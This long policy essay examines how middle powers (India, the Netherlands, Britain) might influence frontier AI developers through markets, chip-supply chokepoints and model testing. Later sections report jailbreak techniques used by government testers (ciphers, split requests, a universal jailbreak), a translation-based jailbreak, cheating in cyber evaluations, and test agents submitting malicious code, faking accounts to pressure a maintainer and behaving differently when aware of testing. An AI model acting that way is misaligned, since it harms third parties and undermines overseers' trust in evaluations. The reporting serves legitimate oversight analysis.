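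In July 2026, while the Indian government was negotiating for access to Anthropic's Mythos, its cyber security agency, CERT-In, was using other models to search for software flaws. These substitutes reportedly offered 60–70% of Mythos' capabilities (IANS' *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026)), though it is unclear how officials measured this, and the models may not have been Indian. The government kept asking for Mythos, so it evidently thought the missing capabilities were worth having. The gap matters because an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender's model missed.

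India also depends on foreign hardware. In February the Emirati company G42 agreed to build a large supercomputer in India with the American chipmaker Cerebras. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) presents the deal as a realistic kind of sovereignty, because the machine is paid for with Emirati money but governed by Indian rules, which keep the data in the country. Those rules can't guarantee the supply of American chips, though, so the deal adds an Emirati partner but leaves India dependent on the United States.

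The AI safety institute, set up in 2025, is a network of existing institutions, each working on its own problem. The technical university IIT Jodhpur, for example, develops deepfake detectors. The Mission also supports 13 projects on topics such as bias, privacy and risk assessment. This work could help Indian regulators judge AI products, but it gives a frontier developer little reason to change or delay a model. Few countries have gone further, since almost every evaluation body in Schwab and colleagues' sample lacks the power to act on its findings.

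### What India's users are worth

In November 2026 Prabhjeet Singh, who runs OpenAI's Indian business, said that India now has more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country and that its number of users had doubled since January (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT's Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026)). He gave no total, but OpenAI had counted more than 100 million in February, so there may now be close to 200 million.

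These users bring in little money, and Singh acknowledged the difficulty of turning them into paying customers. OpenAI launched a plan in India for less than $5 a month, then gave it away for a year to people who signed up from November 2025. If one in twenty of 200 million users paid $4 a month, OpenAI would earn $480 million a year, less than 4% of its reported revenue in 2025. To keep that revenue and avoid losing future customers to a rival, OpenAI would probably accept a condition that cost little to meet, but it probably wouldn't retrain its main model to stay in India.

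Indian customers have already led OpenAI to adapt its products to their tastes, without any help from the state. Vijaye Raji, its head of applications, said that India was shaping how the company builds its products and that OpenAI was working on Hindi voices (Business Standard's *India is shaping how OpenAI builds products, says CTO Vijaye Raji* (2026)).

The government has used its authority over foreign technology companies in other ways:

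- It has proposed a licensing system for training AI on copyrighted work (Mondaq's *TechTicker Issue 73* (2025)). This would affect training itself, but the proposal has no legal force. In July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused interim relief to a news agency that is suing OpenAI, because it found, provisionally, that copyright law allows the company to store the agency's articles for training.
- It asked WhatsApp to hold back a username feature in India, which it feared would help criminals, and gave the company three days to explain itself (IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*).

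The Indian government was bolder with WhatsApp than with frontier developers, probably because it wanted nothing from WhatsApp. While it was considering how to regulate Anthropic, it was also asking for the company's best model to help protect India's banks.

In early June, Rediff's *Indian Firms Gain Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI For Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that some Indian agencies and companies had gained access to Mythos. In July the government was still negotiating, and American export restrictions were the main obstacle. By October CERT-In was testing Mythos on limited data in an isolated environment (Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*).

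This may count as influence, since deciding who can use a model is part of deciding how to release it. But Anthropic was already sharing Mythos with partner countries before the June cut-off, and the terms of India's access are not public. Nothing published links the outcome to the number of Indian users. There is also no public case of the Indian government telling a frontier developer to change a model or lose the Indian market, except perhaps the order it withdrew in 2024.

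### The New Delhi summit

India hosted the AI Impact Summit from 16 to 21 February 2026. It was the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley and the first in a developing country. The organizers recorded 600,000 participants, compared with 100 at Bletchley, according to *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026). More than 20 heads of state attended, as did the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Google DeepMind.

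Before the summit, Ajey Lele predicted in The Wire that India would seek a non-binding declaration and judge it by how many countries and companies supported it. India also wanted investment and a bigger say for developing countries. The government announced more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* by the think tank IAPS. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, put the investment at $200 billion. Such totals should be treated with caution because pledged projects may not be built.

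The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (reproduced by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) covers seven themes, including skills, science, energy use and access to AI resources. The signatories "take note of" a charter on spreading AI more widely, a collection of successful uses to copy, and several other projects, which in diplomacy commits them to less than endorsement would. The declaration also recognizes the Trusted AI Commons, a shared library of technical tools and benchmarks. The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "frontier" or "risk". Its paragraph on security mentions "industry-led voluntary measures" before government policy.

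By the official count, 88 countries and organizations had joined the New Delhi Declaration as of 21 February (News On AIR, *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). The embassy lists 89, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91, presumably because others joined later. The embassy's list includes the United States, China, Russia, Iran, Israel, Britain and every member of the EU, but not Nigeria, South Africa or Pakistan.

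Getting the United States and Britain to sign was an achievement, since neither had signed the main declaration at the Paris summit a year earlier. Lele had expected American reluctance because of a tariff dispute and India's ties with Russia. But Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, explicitly rejected global governance of AI at the New Delhi summit, so he evidently didn't consider the declaration an example of it.

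India probably left out frontier AI because it cared more about development and because the United States might not have signed a stronger text. The 2023 Bletchley Declaration had warned of possible catastrophic harm from the most capable models, and both the United States and China signed it, but the United States had a different administration then.

The companies made separate promises, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture India's AI Trajectory From Consensus to Capability* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and the Canadian company Cohere, along with Sarvam and three other Indian developers. They promised to share anonymized data on how people use AI, so that governments can study its effects on jobs, and to improve how they test models across languages and cultures (IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments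 to include Global South*).

OpenAI published such usage data in June 2026 (*How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*). But Anthropic had been publishing similar data since February 2025, and OpenAI had released both a large study of ChatGPT use and a test of Indian languages and culture before the summit. The companies had mostly promised to continue what they were already doing. IAPS calls the commitments a retreat from those made in Seoul, though it adds that several companies never published the safety frameworks they promised there.

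Testing in more languages could still improve safety. In 2023 researchers at Brown University got around GPT-4's safeguards by translating harmful requests into languages such as Zulu. India has many specialists in its 22 official languages, who could find similar weaknesses that an American developer might miss. The commitment would have done more for safety if the companies had promised to run such tests before release and publish the results.

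Supporters praised the summit's broader agenda. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) credits India with adding economic growth and social inclusion to an agenda that had centered on frontier risks. Vaishnaw said in DT Next that the company commitments put India "at the forefront" of a view of AI governance led by developing countries. Alanoca and Okolo also welcome a less Western agenda and the decision to admit people without an invitation, a first for the summit series.

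Alanoca and Okolo argue that companies dominated the summit. Civil society groups were shut out of the main discussions while technology executives took part, and one panel that raised the problem got the last slot of the last day in a distant room. In their view, this let companies decide what words such as "sovereignty" and "regulation" mean. They and IAPS would probably disagree about what the summit should have discussed, since Alanoca and Okolo want more on power and accountability and IAPS looks mainly for frontier risks. But neither found anything in the summit's results that would make a developer behave differently.

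### Strategic autonomy

India's foreign policy aims for strategic autonomy, which means working with every major power without promising exclusive loyalty to any. This approach grew out of India's refusal to join either side in the Cold War.

The policy has brought India closer to Washington on AI without cutting it off from other countries. India joined the American-led Pax Silica group during the summit, while taking Emirati money for a supercomputer and discussing cooperation with France and the EU. It also secured Chinese and Russian signatures for its declaration. In Joshi's view, most countries cannot realistically be completely self-sufficient, but they can depend on several partners and keep some choice.

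Speakers at the summit often invoked "sovereignty", but they used the word in different ways. Modi associated it with Indian-built AI and with people owning the data they generate. French President Macron meant independence from a few powerful companies, and he praised India for building small models that run on phones. Kratsios meant that countries should own and use the best technology, preferably American. A text that defined the word would have lost the support of at least one of the three.

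### Broker or bystander

India's supporters hope that these relationships can make it a broker. Rules for frontier AI need support from governments that distrust each other, and India can talk to nearly all of them. It could also bring in countries that richer states have left out. Schwab and colleagues note that no African or South Asian state helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention, one of the few binding treaties on the subject. Kenya or Indonesia might consider a proposal to report serious AI incidents more seriously if it came from India than from the EU, because an EU proposal might look like interference.

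The opposing argument is that India can talk to everyone only because it asks little of them. Some countries would not have signed a declaration that set limits on frontier models. India also needs American models and chips, which makes it risky to press Washington about how developers behave. Similarly, India stopped voting against the UN resolution on autonomous weapons only after its sponsors had softened the text.

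India currently requires no evaluation of an AI model before release, which makes it harder for the country to lead. In October 2026 Vaishnaw urged the countries with the three or four leading AI ecosystems to agree on shared principles for evaluating AI. At Davos in January he had placed India in the first group of AI nations (Digital India's *India in first bouquet of AI Nations, focused on diffusion and ROI*). If India joins talks on those principles, the other countries will want to know what it requires of developers at home.

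Strategic autonomy is compatible with strong rules. France uses the same phrase for its own policy and is bound by the AI Act. A broker can also present a demanding draft and stay on good terms with both sides, as the Dutch chair did in the talks on autonomous weapons. In New Delhi, India had the guests and the attention but chose a text that required almost nothing of the participants.

India has been stricter when it thought a subject important enough. Since 2022 CERT-In has required companies to report cyber incidents within six hours. The same directions required VPN services, which hide their users' locations, to keep customer records for years, and several providers removed their servers from India in protest. Companies would find it much easier to accept a duty to tell CERT-In when an AI agent escapes from a test and reaches an Indian computer. OpenAI already writes such reports for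 the EU, so sending India a copy would take little extra work, and it would be very unlikely to abandon its largest group of users to avoid doing so.

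## Control over parts of the supply chain

A country with few paying customers can still matter to AI developers if it makes something they cannot get elsewhere. Several democratic middle powers control chokepoints, steps in the supply chain with so few suppliers that withholding the product would stop everyone further along. In principle, this gives them leverage over the US government as well as the developers.

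### From a Dutch machine to a data center

ASML, a company based in Veldhoven in the Netherlands, builds machines that print the circuits of AI chips onto discs of silicon called wafers. Its best machines, which no other company makes, use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose very short wavelength allows the finest patterns. Dylan explains in *Challenges to Chokepoints* that a laser hits 50,000 droplets of tin a second, each of them twice, and heats them to about 220,000°C so that they give off this light. Air and glass would absorb the light, so mirrors guide it to the wafer through a vacuum.

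Zeiss and Trumpf, the German companies that make the mirrors and the lasers, are almost as hard to replace. Japanese companies supply much of the silicon and most of the photoresist, a coating that hardens or softens where light strikes it. In Taiwan, TSMC uses all this to make the processors, which are often designed by the American company Nvidia. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. TSMC joins the processors and memory, then other firms build them into servers and ship them to data centers, many of which are in the United States.

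Some of these positions are stronger than others. Nobody else can supply an EUV machine or its mirrors. But TSMC has weaker competitors in Samsung and Intel, and the American company Micron also makes high-bandwidth memory. Losing one of the Asian suppliers would therefore cause a severe shortage rather than a complete stop. These suppliers also depend on one another. Pham and Scholten argue in *The Chain of Peace* (2026) that even an army that seized TSMC's plants could not run them without Dutch, German, Japanese and American suppliers.

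India contributes less to the supply chain than its size suggests. *India Signs the Pax Silica* (Bhandari 2026) notes that Indian firms are among the world's top ten suppliers of switchgear and of the backup power systems that large data centers use. By a common estimate, about a fifth of the world's chip designers work in India, many of them for American companies. Neither is a chokepoint, because a data center can buy its switchgear from a European firm, and a government that tried to withhold its engineers' work would mostly drive them abroad.

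### If the Netherlands stopped supplying

ASML makes about 70 EUV machines a year, according to Dylan. The Dutch government could ban exports of new machines. It could also withdraw spare parts and the engineers ASML stations at its customers' plants. The most drastic step would be to switch machines off remotely. Pham and Scholten mention reports that ASML and TSMC have developed a way to do this in case of a hostile takeover.

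No public source says how soon any of these steps would slow the training of frontier models, but a rough model gives an idea. Assume that:

- chipmakers have 350 working EUV machines
- AI chips and their memory take up 30% of the machines' time, equal to 105 machines
- AI companies want 50% more machine time every year
- makers of phone, laptop and other chips never give up more than half of the total
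- a chip needs six months to get from the start of production to a running data center.

If only the supply of new machines stops, AI companies can keep growing for about 15 months by outbidding phone makers, until they reach their limit of 175 machines. Developers notice six months later. Suppose parts and service stop too, and 5% of the remaining machines break down every month. The limit then falls while demand rises, and the two meet after six months, when 257 machines still work and AI companies have half of them. After ten months, AI chip production is back to where it started, and it keeps falling.

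| What the Dutch stop | What fails first | When developers run short of new chips |
|---|---|---|
| New machines | Plans for new chip plants | After about 21 months |
| New machines, parts and service | Supplies of phone and laptop chips | After about 12 months |
| The same, and they disable machines remotely | All production with EUV machines | Within about 6 months |

Existing data centers and the models in them keep running in all three cases. In the first case, developers still get as many new chips each year as before, but that number stops growing. The results depend heavily on the assumptions. For example, if AI already took up half of the machine time, the 21 months would shrink to six.

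Developers could also reduce the effect of the shortage by shifting chips from serving customers to training, or by finding ways to train the same model with less computing. TSMC could go back to the older lithography machines used to make Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip of 2020. Its successor, the H100, is about three times as fast, so training on A100s would be possible, but slow and expensive. A Dutch cutoff would therefore be a poor way to halt a particular model that worried a government. It would take effect too late and would affect phone buyers before AI researchers.

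### Why the leverage is weaker than it looks

Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) write that ASML gives Europe "great leverage". Dylan tested this claim by interviewing former American and Dutch officials about their negotiations from 2022 to 2024, when the United States wanted the Netherlands to restrict sales to China of ASML's second-best type of machine.

The Netherlands seems to have had some influence. The United States restricted its own equipment makers first, and a senior official called this a "down payment" on a deal with allies. After the Dutch and US governments reached an agreement in January 2023, ASML could keep shipping machines to China for another year. China's share of its sales rose from 14% to 29% in 2023.

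But the interviews suggest that the two sides had agreed on the timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked some of the licenses in January 2024 after American complaints. None of the former American officials said they had held back for fear of Dutch retaliation. They held back mainly because President Biden wanted good relations with allies, and several regretted not pushing harder. By the test of influence used here, the United States changed Dutch behavior rather than the reverse.

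This evidence is good but not decisive. Former officials have little reason to admit that a small ally worried them. The Dutch also wanted to sell more machines, so they never threatened to cut off TSMC or Intel. The case shows that holding a chokepoint doesn't by itself worry Washington, but not how Washington would respond to an explicit threat.

Such a threat would face an immediate legal problem, because the United States can use its foreign direct product rule to apply export controls to goods made abroad with American technology or software. ASML's machines easily fall under the rule, since their light source comes from an ASML subsidiary in San Diego and much of the research happens in Connecticut. One former official described the rule as a "pistol on the table" during the talks. Washington could not use export controls to make ASML deliver a machine, because they can only forbid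 sales. But it could stop the light sources from leaving California, which would leave ASML with no EUV machines to sell.

The United States could also retaliate outside the chip industry. The Netherlands, Germany and Japan rely on the United States for their defense, and South Korea and Taiwan have even more to lose because they have dangerous neighbors. *Technological Chokepoints*, a paper for the Tony Blair Institute (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026), adds that the Netherlands depends on a financial system that the United States largely controls.

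The loss of income would be very uneven. At a starting price of about $220 million each, 70 EUV machines a year bring in at least $15 billion, about 2% of what four American technology companies planned to spend on data centers and equipment in 2026. Those plans depend on ASML, but its position is weaker than this suggests because it has only a few large customers for these machines. Sim and colleagues think that cutting off a key market could bring the company down. ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU. It could charge much more for its machines without a confrontation, as Dylan notes, but that would make AI more expensive without changing how anyone tests or releases a model.

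Every use of a chokepoint also encourages the target to find a way around it. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labor, Japan tightened export controls on three materials that South Korea used to make chips and displays, including photoresist. South Korean chip plants kept running on stockpiles and other supplies, while the government paid for research into domestic substitutes. China has responded in the same way, on a larger scale, to losing access to ASML's best machines. Pham and Scholten cite estimates that it will have no working EUV machine of its own before 2030. The United States would start from a better position than China because it already makes some of the most difficult parts.

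Dylan concludes that a chokepoint gives a country leverage only if the other side can't easily replace the product, would lose more than the country that withholds it, and can't retaliate hard enough to make that country give in. ASML clearly meets the first condition and perhaps the second, but the Netherlands alone doesn't meet the third. Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could make retaliation harder by acting with the Netherlands, but they would all have to accept the same military risk.

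### Insurance or restraint

Leicht, now a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, sees a place in the supply chain mainly as insurance. He thinks a middle power should contribute something strategic that gives a friendly great power a good reason to keep sharing its best models. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* summarizes his advice to look for what will stay scarce if intelligence becomes abundant, such as ASML's machines and chipmaking. Chatham House proposes formal agreements in which developers guarantee long-term access in return for a country's specialized products.

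Control over parts of the supply chain did not protect countries' access to Fable 5 in June 2026. Dutch, Japanese and South Korean users lost it at the same time as everyone else, although the American AI industry could not do without their countries' products. The cut-off was short, and the US government might treat these countries better in a longer one.

Forethought wants a more explicit bargain, in which allies supply chips and the United States supplies frontier AI. If Washington refused, Forethought recommends that the allies turn to China, which would include selling it chips and equipment. Forethought worries that the United States could break the bargain once it has superintelligence and no longer needs the allies. It therefore suggests that, at a much later stage, they demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centers if they lost access to the AI. No American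 government would agree to this today. A Dutch threat to supply China is nearly as implausible, because the Netherlands has already restricted its sales there at Washington's request.

Brookings rejects threats altogether. It says that the positions Europe, Japan and South Korea hold as suppliers of goods including optics, measuring equipment, wafers and memory "should not be treated as instruments of pressure". It expects the United States to react even to a cautious joint effort by middle powers. The United States could attach conditions to sales of advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, put tariffs on semiconductors or use its military alliances to discourage countries from taking part. Brookings hopes that both sides will hold back once they see how much they depend on each other.

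In practice, Brookings and Leicht would probably give the Dutch government much the same advice, which is to protect ASML and avoid talking about cutting anyone off. This is sensible if the aim is to keep trading, but it offers little to a government that wants OpenAI to test its models differently, because it involves no requests. Success would also be almost impossible to observe, since it would consist of restrictions that Washington considered but never imposed.

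### A coalition against superintelligence

Conjecture, an AI company, and ControlAI, a campaign group, want middle powers to use trade, and force as a last resort, to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence. ControlAI's founder, Miotti (2026), argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

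Members of the proposed coalition would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. They would agree on red lines for AI research and a penalty for crossing each one, ranging from tighter export controls through sanctions and embargoes to complete economic isolation. All members would impose the penalties together so that no country faced retaliation alone. In extreme cases, they would treat dangerous research like an imminent armed attack and claim a right to self-defense.

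The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. India and the EU could narrowly meet both conditions by themselves, with roughly 21% of output and 23% of population. Without India, the population condition would be much harder to meet, because the EU, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have only about 9% of the world's people.

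The plan rests on several premises:

- Superintelligence would either escape human control or give its owner power over everyone else, so middle powers lose whoever builds it.
- Members can find out about dangerous research in time to respond.
- The coalition controls goods or markets that a superpower can't quickly replace.
- Members carry out the penalties even when this is expensive.
- The superpowers still care more about trade than about winning the race.

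The first premise gives members a common interest, but each could still gain by leaving. Suppose that membership costs a country $50 billion, and that the country values each percentage-point reduction in the risk from superintelligence at $200 billion. If its departure raised the risk by only 0.1 points, it would lose $20 billion in safety and save $50 billion, so it would leave. If thirty such members left for the same reason, the risk would rise by three points, and each would lose $600 billion in safety to save $50 billion.

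For the Netherlands, by contrast, leaving would cost $400 billion if losing ASML raised the risk by two points, so the Dutch would stay unless Washington offered them more than $350 billion. The members whose departure would raise the risk most therefore have the strongest reason to stay. But Washington would know this too, and would make its strongest offers and threats to the Dutch government.

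The ban on trade with outsiders is meant to solve this problem. If leaving also cost the small country $40 billion in trade with the remaining members, it would lose $60 billion by leaving, $10 billion more than by staying, so it would stay. The ban works well for a large coalition. But if the coalition made up only 20% of the world economy, most members would trade more with outsiders than with one another, and an American tariff that cost the country another $15 billion for staying would be enough to make it leave. The threshold ensures that the first countries to sign don't have to act alone, but it doesn't protect them from this pressure once the agreement takes effect.

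MIRI, a research institute that also wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has answered a similar objection to its own proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). MIRI says an agreement can work without every country if its members control advanced chips, the plants that make them and access to cloud computing. But the United States and China would lead the coalition MIRI proposes. A coalition of middle powers would have most of the plants but would lack Nvidia's designs and the big American cloud companies, so MIRI's answer only partly applies to it.

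Timing is a bigger problem than defection. In the rough model above, a ban on new machines takes almost two years to affect developers, so members would have to impose it and accept the losses long before anyone crossed a red line. The plan's supporters accept that even total isolation might fail once a superpower believes superintelligence is within reach. The coalition would then have to choose between giving up and attacking data centers in a nuclear-armed country. Few governments would sign an agreement that could lead them to that choice.

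The plan looks more likely to work if at least one superpower already has doubts. Supporters hope each superpower will eventually see that it could isolate the other by joining. A government in Washington or Beijing that wanted to stop, but feared its rival would not, might welcome a coalition ready to punish the rival. The coalition would then be helping a superpower do something it already partly wanted to do. That is easier to imagine, though it is less than the plan promises.

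### Pax Silica

Most of the countries that hold chokepoints have already joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that began in December 2025. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), the group aims to make the supply of minerals, energy, chips and AI infrastructure less vulnerable. The first signatories were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 the group had 25 signatories (Brookings counts 24).

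India was not invited at first, which worried some Indian commentators, but it signed in February 2026 during its own AI summit. Bhandari thinks the attraction was AI rather than chips. The founding declaration mentions "artificial intelligence" seven times and "semiconductors" once, and it promises trusted partners access to the whole range of AI technology. The promise was a clear improvement for India. In January 2025 the Biden administration had put it in a second tier of countries that needed licenses for advanced chips, under a rule the Trump administration withdrew four months later.

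The EU took longer to join Pax Silica. On 27 March 2026 the member states did not authorize the European Commission to negotiate, and diplomats blamed France. Agence Europe's *Pax Silica and semi-conductors* (2026) reports France's reply that seven other countries had also asked for clarification. According to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*, France had described the initiative as an attempt to colonize Europe and thought it contradicted the EU's plans to rely less on foreign technology. Supporters answered that Europe could not secure its chip supply alone and would have more say inside the group. Finland and Sweden had already signed on their own.

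France dropped its opposition after the Commission gave guarantees about how the initiative would work and the member states' role in it, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*. The member states agreed on 3 June, and the Commission signed on 25 June. There is no sign that France also won concessions from Washington. Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) objects that the European Parliament never debated the decision and that the Commission published no assessment of its effects.

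Germany and the Netherlands signed up to Pax Silica at the same summit in Washington, while the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic was still in force. Membership had not exempted Britain, Japan or India from that order. The summit's other main result was a declaration on AI's opportunities. Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to IANS' *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). A European government that wanted to make sales of chip equipment conditional on safety tests would get no help from the group. A draft American letter suggests that members should stay out of initiatives that conflict with Pax Silica.

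On 15 November 2026, ten members went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), they agreed to protect sensitive technology, including materials, software and know-how that could give an enemy a military advantage. They also agreed to protect infrastructure such as ports, power grids and communications networks, and proposed five working groups on policies that favor innovation, the use of AI in industry, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security.

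The declaration does not specify how its signatories will do any of this. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much the American government has spent from its $250 million Pax Silica fund, announced in March. The declaration does not mention China, but *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle".

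That circle leaves out the Netherlands, Germany and Taiwan, which between them supply the lithography machines, the mirrors and most of the leading chips. Apart from the United States, Japan and South Korea are the only signatories with a major chokepoint. They have now agreed to guard their technology more closely, as Washington wanted. In return, they could have asked for a promise that future American orders like the one in June would exempt members. The declaration stresses "mutually beneficial access" to new technology, but that phrase is too general to stop the Commerce Department from issuing another such order.

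## Testing models and verifying claims

A government can also gain influence by testing models for developers before release. Developers need to know how a model could help a criminal or a foreign spy, and few people outside the companies can find out. Britain founded its AI Security Institute in November 2023 to do this work. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that ten other countries have since set up similar bodies, often with British help.

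### How the British institute works

The AI Security Institute has a budget of £66 million a year, roughly what four big American technology companies spend on data centers and equipment in an hour. It employs more than 100 technical staff and has priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing.

The institute gets access to models through agreements with individual companies, including Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and, since May 2026, Microsoft. The agreements that Britain has published are general and not legally binding, so in practice each developer decides which version of a model to share and how long before release. For some tests, the institute uses a model with its safeguards switched off to see what an attacker could do after getting around them.

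Some tests measure what a model can do. In the cyber tests, for example, an AI agent attempts a simulated attack with many steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these simulations. In other tests, staff try to trick a model into giving forbidden help, or watch whether an agent does things its user didn't intend.

Test results depend heavily on how testers set up the test. The AI Security Institute found that agents solve harder tasks when they can use more computing power, so a test with a low computing limit makes a model look safer than it is. In July 2026, the institute also reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is.

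The institute tells the developer and officials in Britain and allied countries what it found, and publishes some of the results. The developer has no legal duty to the institute to act on the findings.

### What developers have changed

The clearest examples are from 2025. That September, the institute described its voluntary security work with Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies published their own accounts. Anthropic had let British and American government testers attack several versions of its classifiers, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons. The testers got past some versions by writing in cipher or splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces. They also built a universal jailbreak, a method that works for a wide range of forbidden requests. Anthropic said this had led it to restructure its safeguards rather than just block that one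 method. OpenAI said the British testers had sent it more than a dozen reports about the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and that it had fixed flaws and retrained filters in response.

This is better evidence of influence than most middle powers can show. Both companies said they made a change because of the testers' findings, and the new safeguards applied to users everywhere. But the companies had asked for help finding these weaknesses and had good reason to fix them. A finding that gave a company reason to postpone a profitable release would be a harder test of influence. No developer appears to have said publicly that it postponed or abandoned a model because of the institute.

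In July 2026, during one of the institute's own tests, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had left the agents connected to the internet. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions in ten test runs, though it says no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were in a test, so their behavior outside tests may have improved less than their behavior in the replay. The institute has since tightened its own security, without which it would have little credibility in asking developers to isolate their tests.

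The institute can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, which matters most for Chinese models. In July 2026 it and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was behind the leading American models at cyberattacks. In a separate study, the British institute found that two other Chinese models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Governments can use these results to judge how far ahead frontier models are in one dangerous field, but there is no public sign that a Chinese developer has changed a model because of them.

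### Would legal powers help?

Britain probably has the best AI testing institute in the world, but this hasn't guaranteed it access to frontier models. In early September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute, while OpenAI let the institute test its new Astra model. This was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute, according to a Financial Times story that Jones (2026) summarizes in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. Only American organizations received the model, and Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to others, so the decision may have had more to do with Washington than with any reluctance at Anthropic. In June, the prime minister's office had already lobbied the White House for an exemption from the order against Anthropic, as Ingham (2026) reports in *Cut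 off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump*.

Critics therefore say that such an institute has influence only when developers find it convenient. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, argues similarly that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to models before release, or that a company will act if the institute thinks a model is more dangerous than the company does. The committee wants Parliament to fill ten gaps in the law, including the lack of any right to examine models or power to halt their release.

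In October 2026, the British government proposed an addition to a cybersecurity bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026).

Defenders of the voluntary approach reply that such powers could make companies less willing to cooperate with the institute, which depends on their help. A law can require a company to hand over a model, but it is much harder to require engineers to explain which filter they trust least or to share unfinished versions of it. If the institute could use a finding to block a release, the company's lawyers would want to check everything its engineers told the testers. An American company could also release a model at home first and in Britain later, since Britain is a much smaller market than the EU.

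It is hard to find evidence for this beyond its plausibility.

No developer is known to have stopped cooperating because a country passed a law, and the September case shows that access can lapse without such a law. The EU's experience is mixed, since OpenAI and Anthropic didn't volunteer enough information about the 2026 hacks despite the Commission's legal powers.

Britain could give a separate AI regulator the power to demand access or stop a release, and the institute could remain a technical partner. In aviation, Britain already has a similar arrangement. Its air accident investigators can't punish anyone, which makes pilots and airlines more willing to talk to them, while a separate regulator can ground aircraft. The separation in AI would never be complete, because the regulator would want to know what the institute had found.

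### The international network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, which are institutes and similar bodies from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It dropped "safety" from its name a year later, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

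Members have run three joint tests:

- In late 2024, several members tested the same Llama model from Meta and found that small differences in method changed the results.
- In 2025, members led by Singapore put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages. The strength of the safeguards varied by language, and automatic graders sometimes disagreed with human ones.
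- A test of AI agents, also in 2025, covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks. The members were mainly trying to learn how to test agents, so they put less weight on the scores.

These exercises taught the testers a lot, but they didn't require developers to do anything. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement that the members published in February 2026, including that testers should say what an evaluation is for before they run it. The members' first detailed guide followed in July. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, covers existing automated tests, but not tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, or how to interpret results. It therefore leaves out most of the work that has led developers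 to change something.

The French institute advises testers with little money to start by asking which decision a result will inform, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). This is good advice, but the Network finds it hard to follow because it has no decisions of its own to make. Among its members, the EU's AI Office is best placed to use the results because it can also enforce the AI Act.

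India is not a member, although the Network planned to meet during the New Delhi summit. The 2025 test covered ten languages, including Telugu, which tens of millions of Indians speak, but no Indian institute took part. Indian newspapers differ on whether the country has a proper institute. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) describes the existing one as working on testing and standards, while an opinion article a week later, Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), calls for one as if India had none. Either view is reasonable, because the existing institute is a network of research projects.

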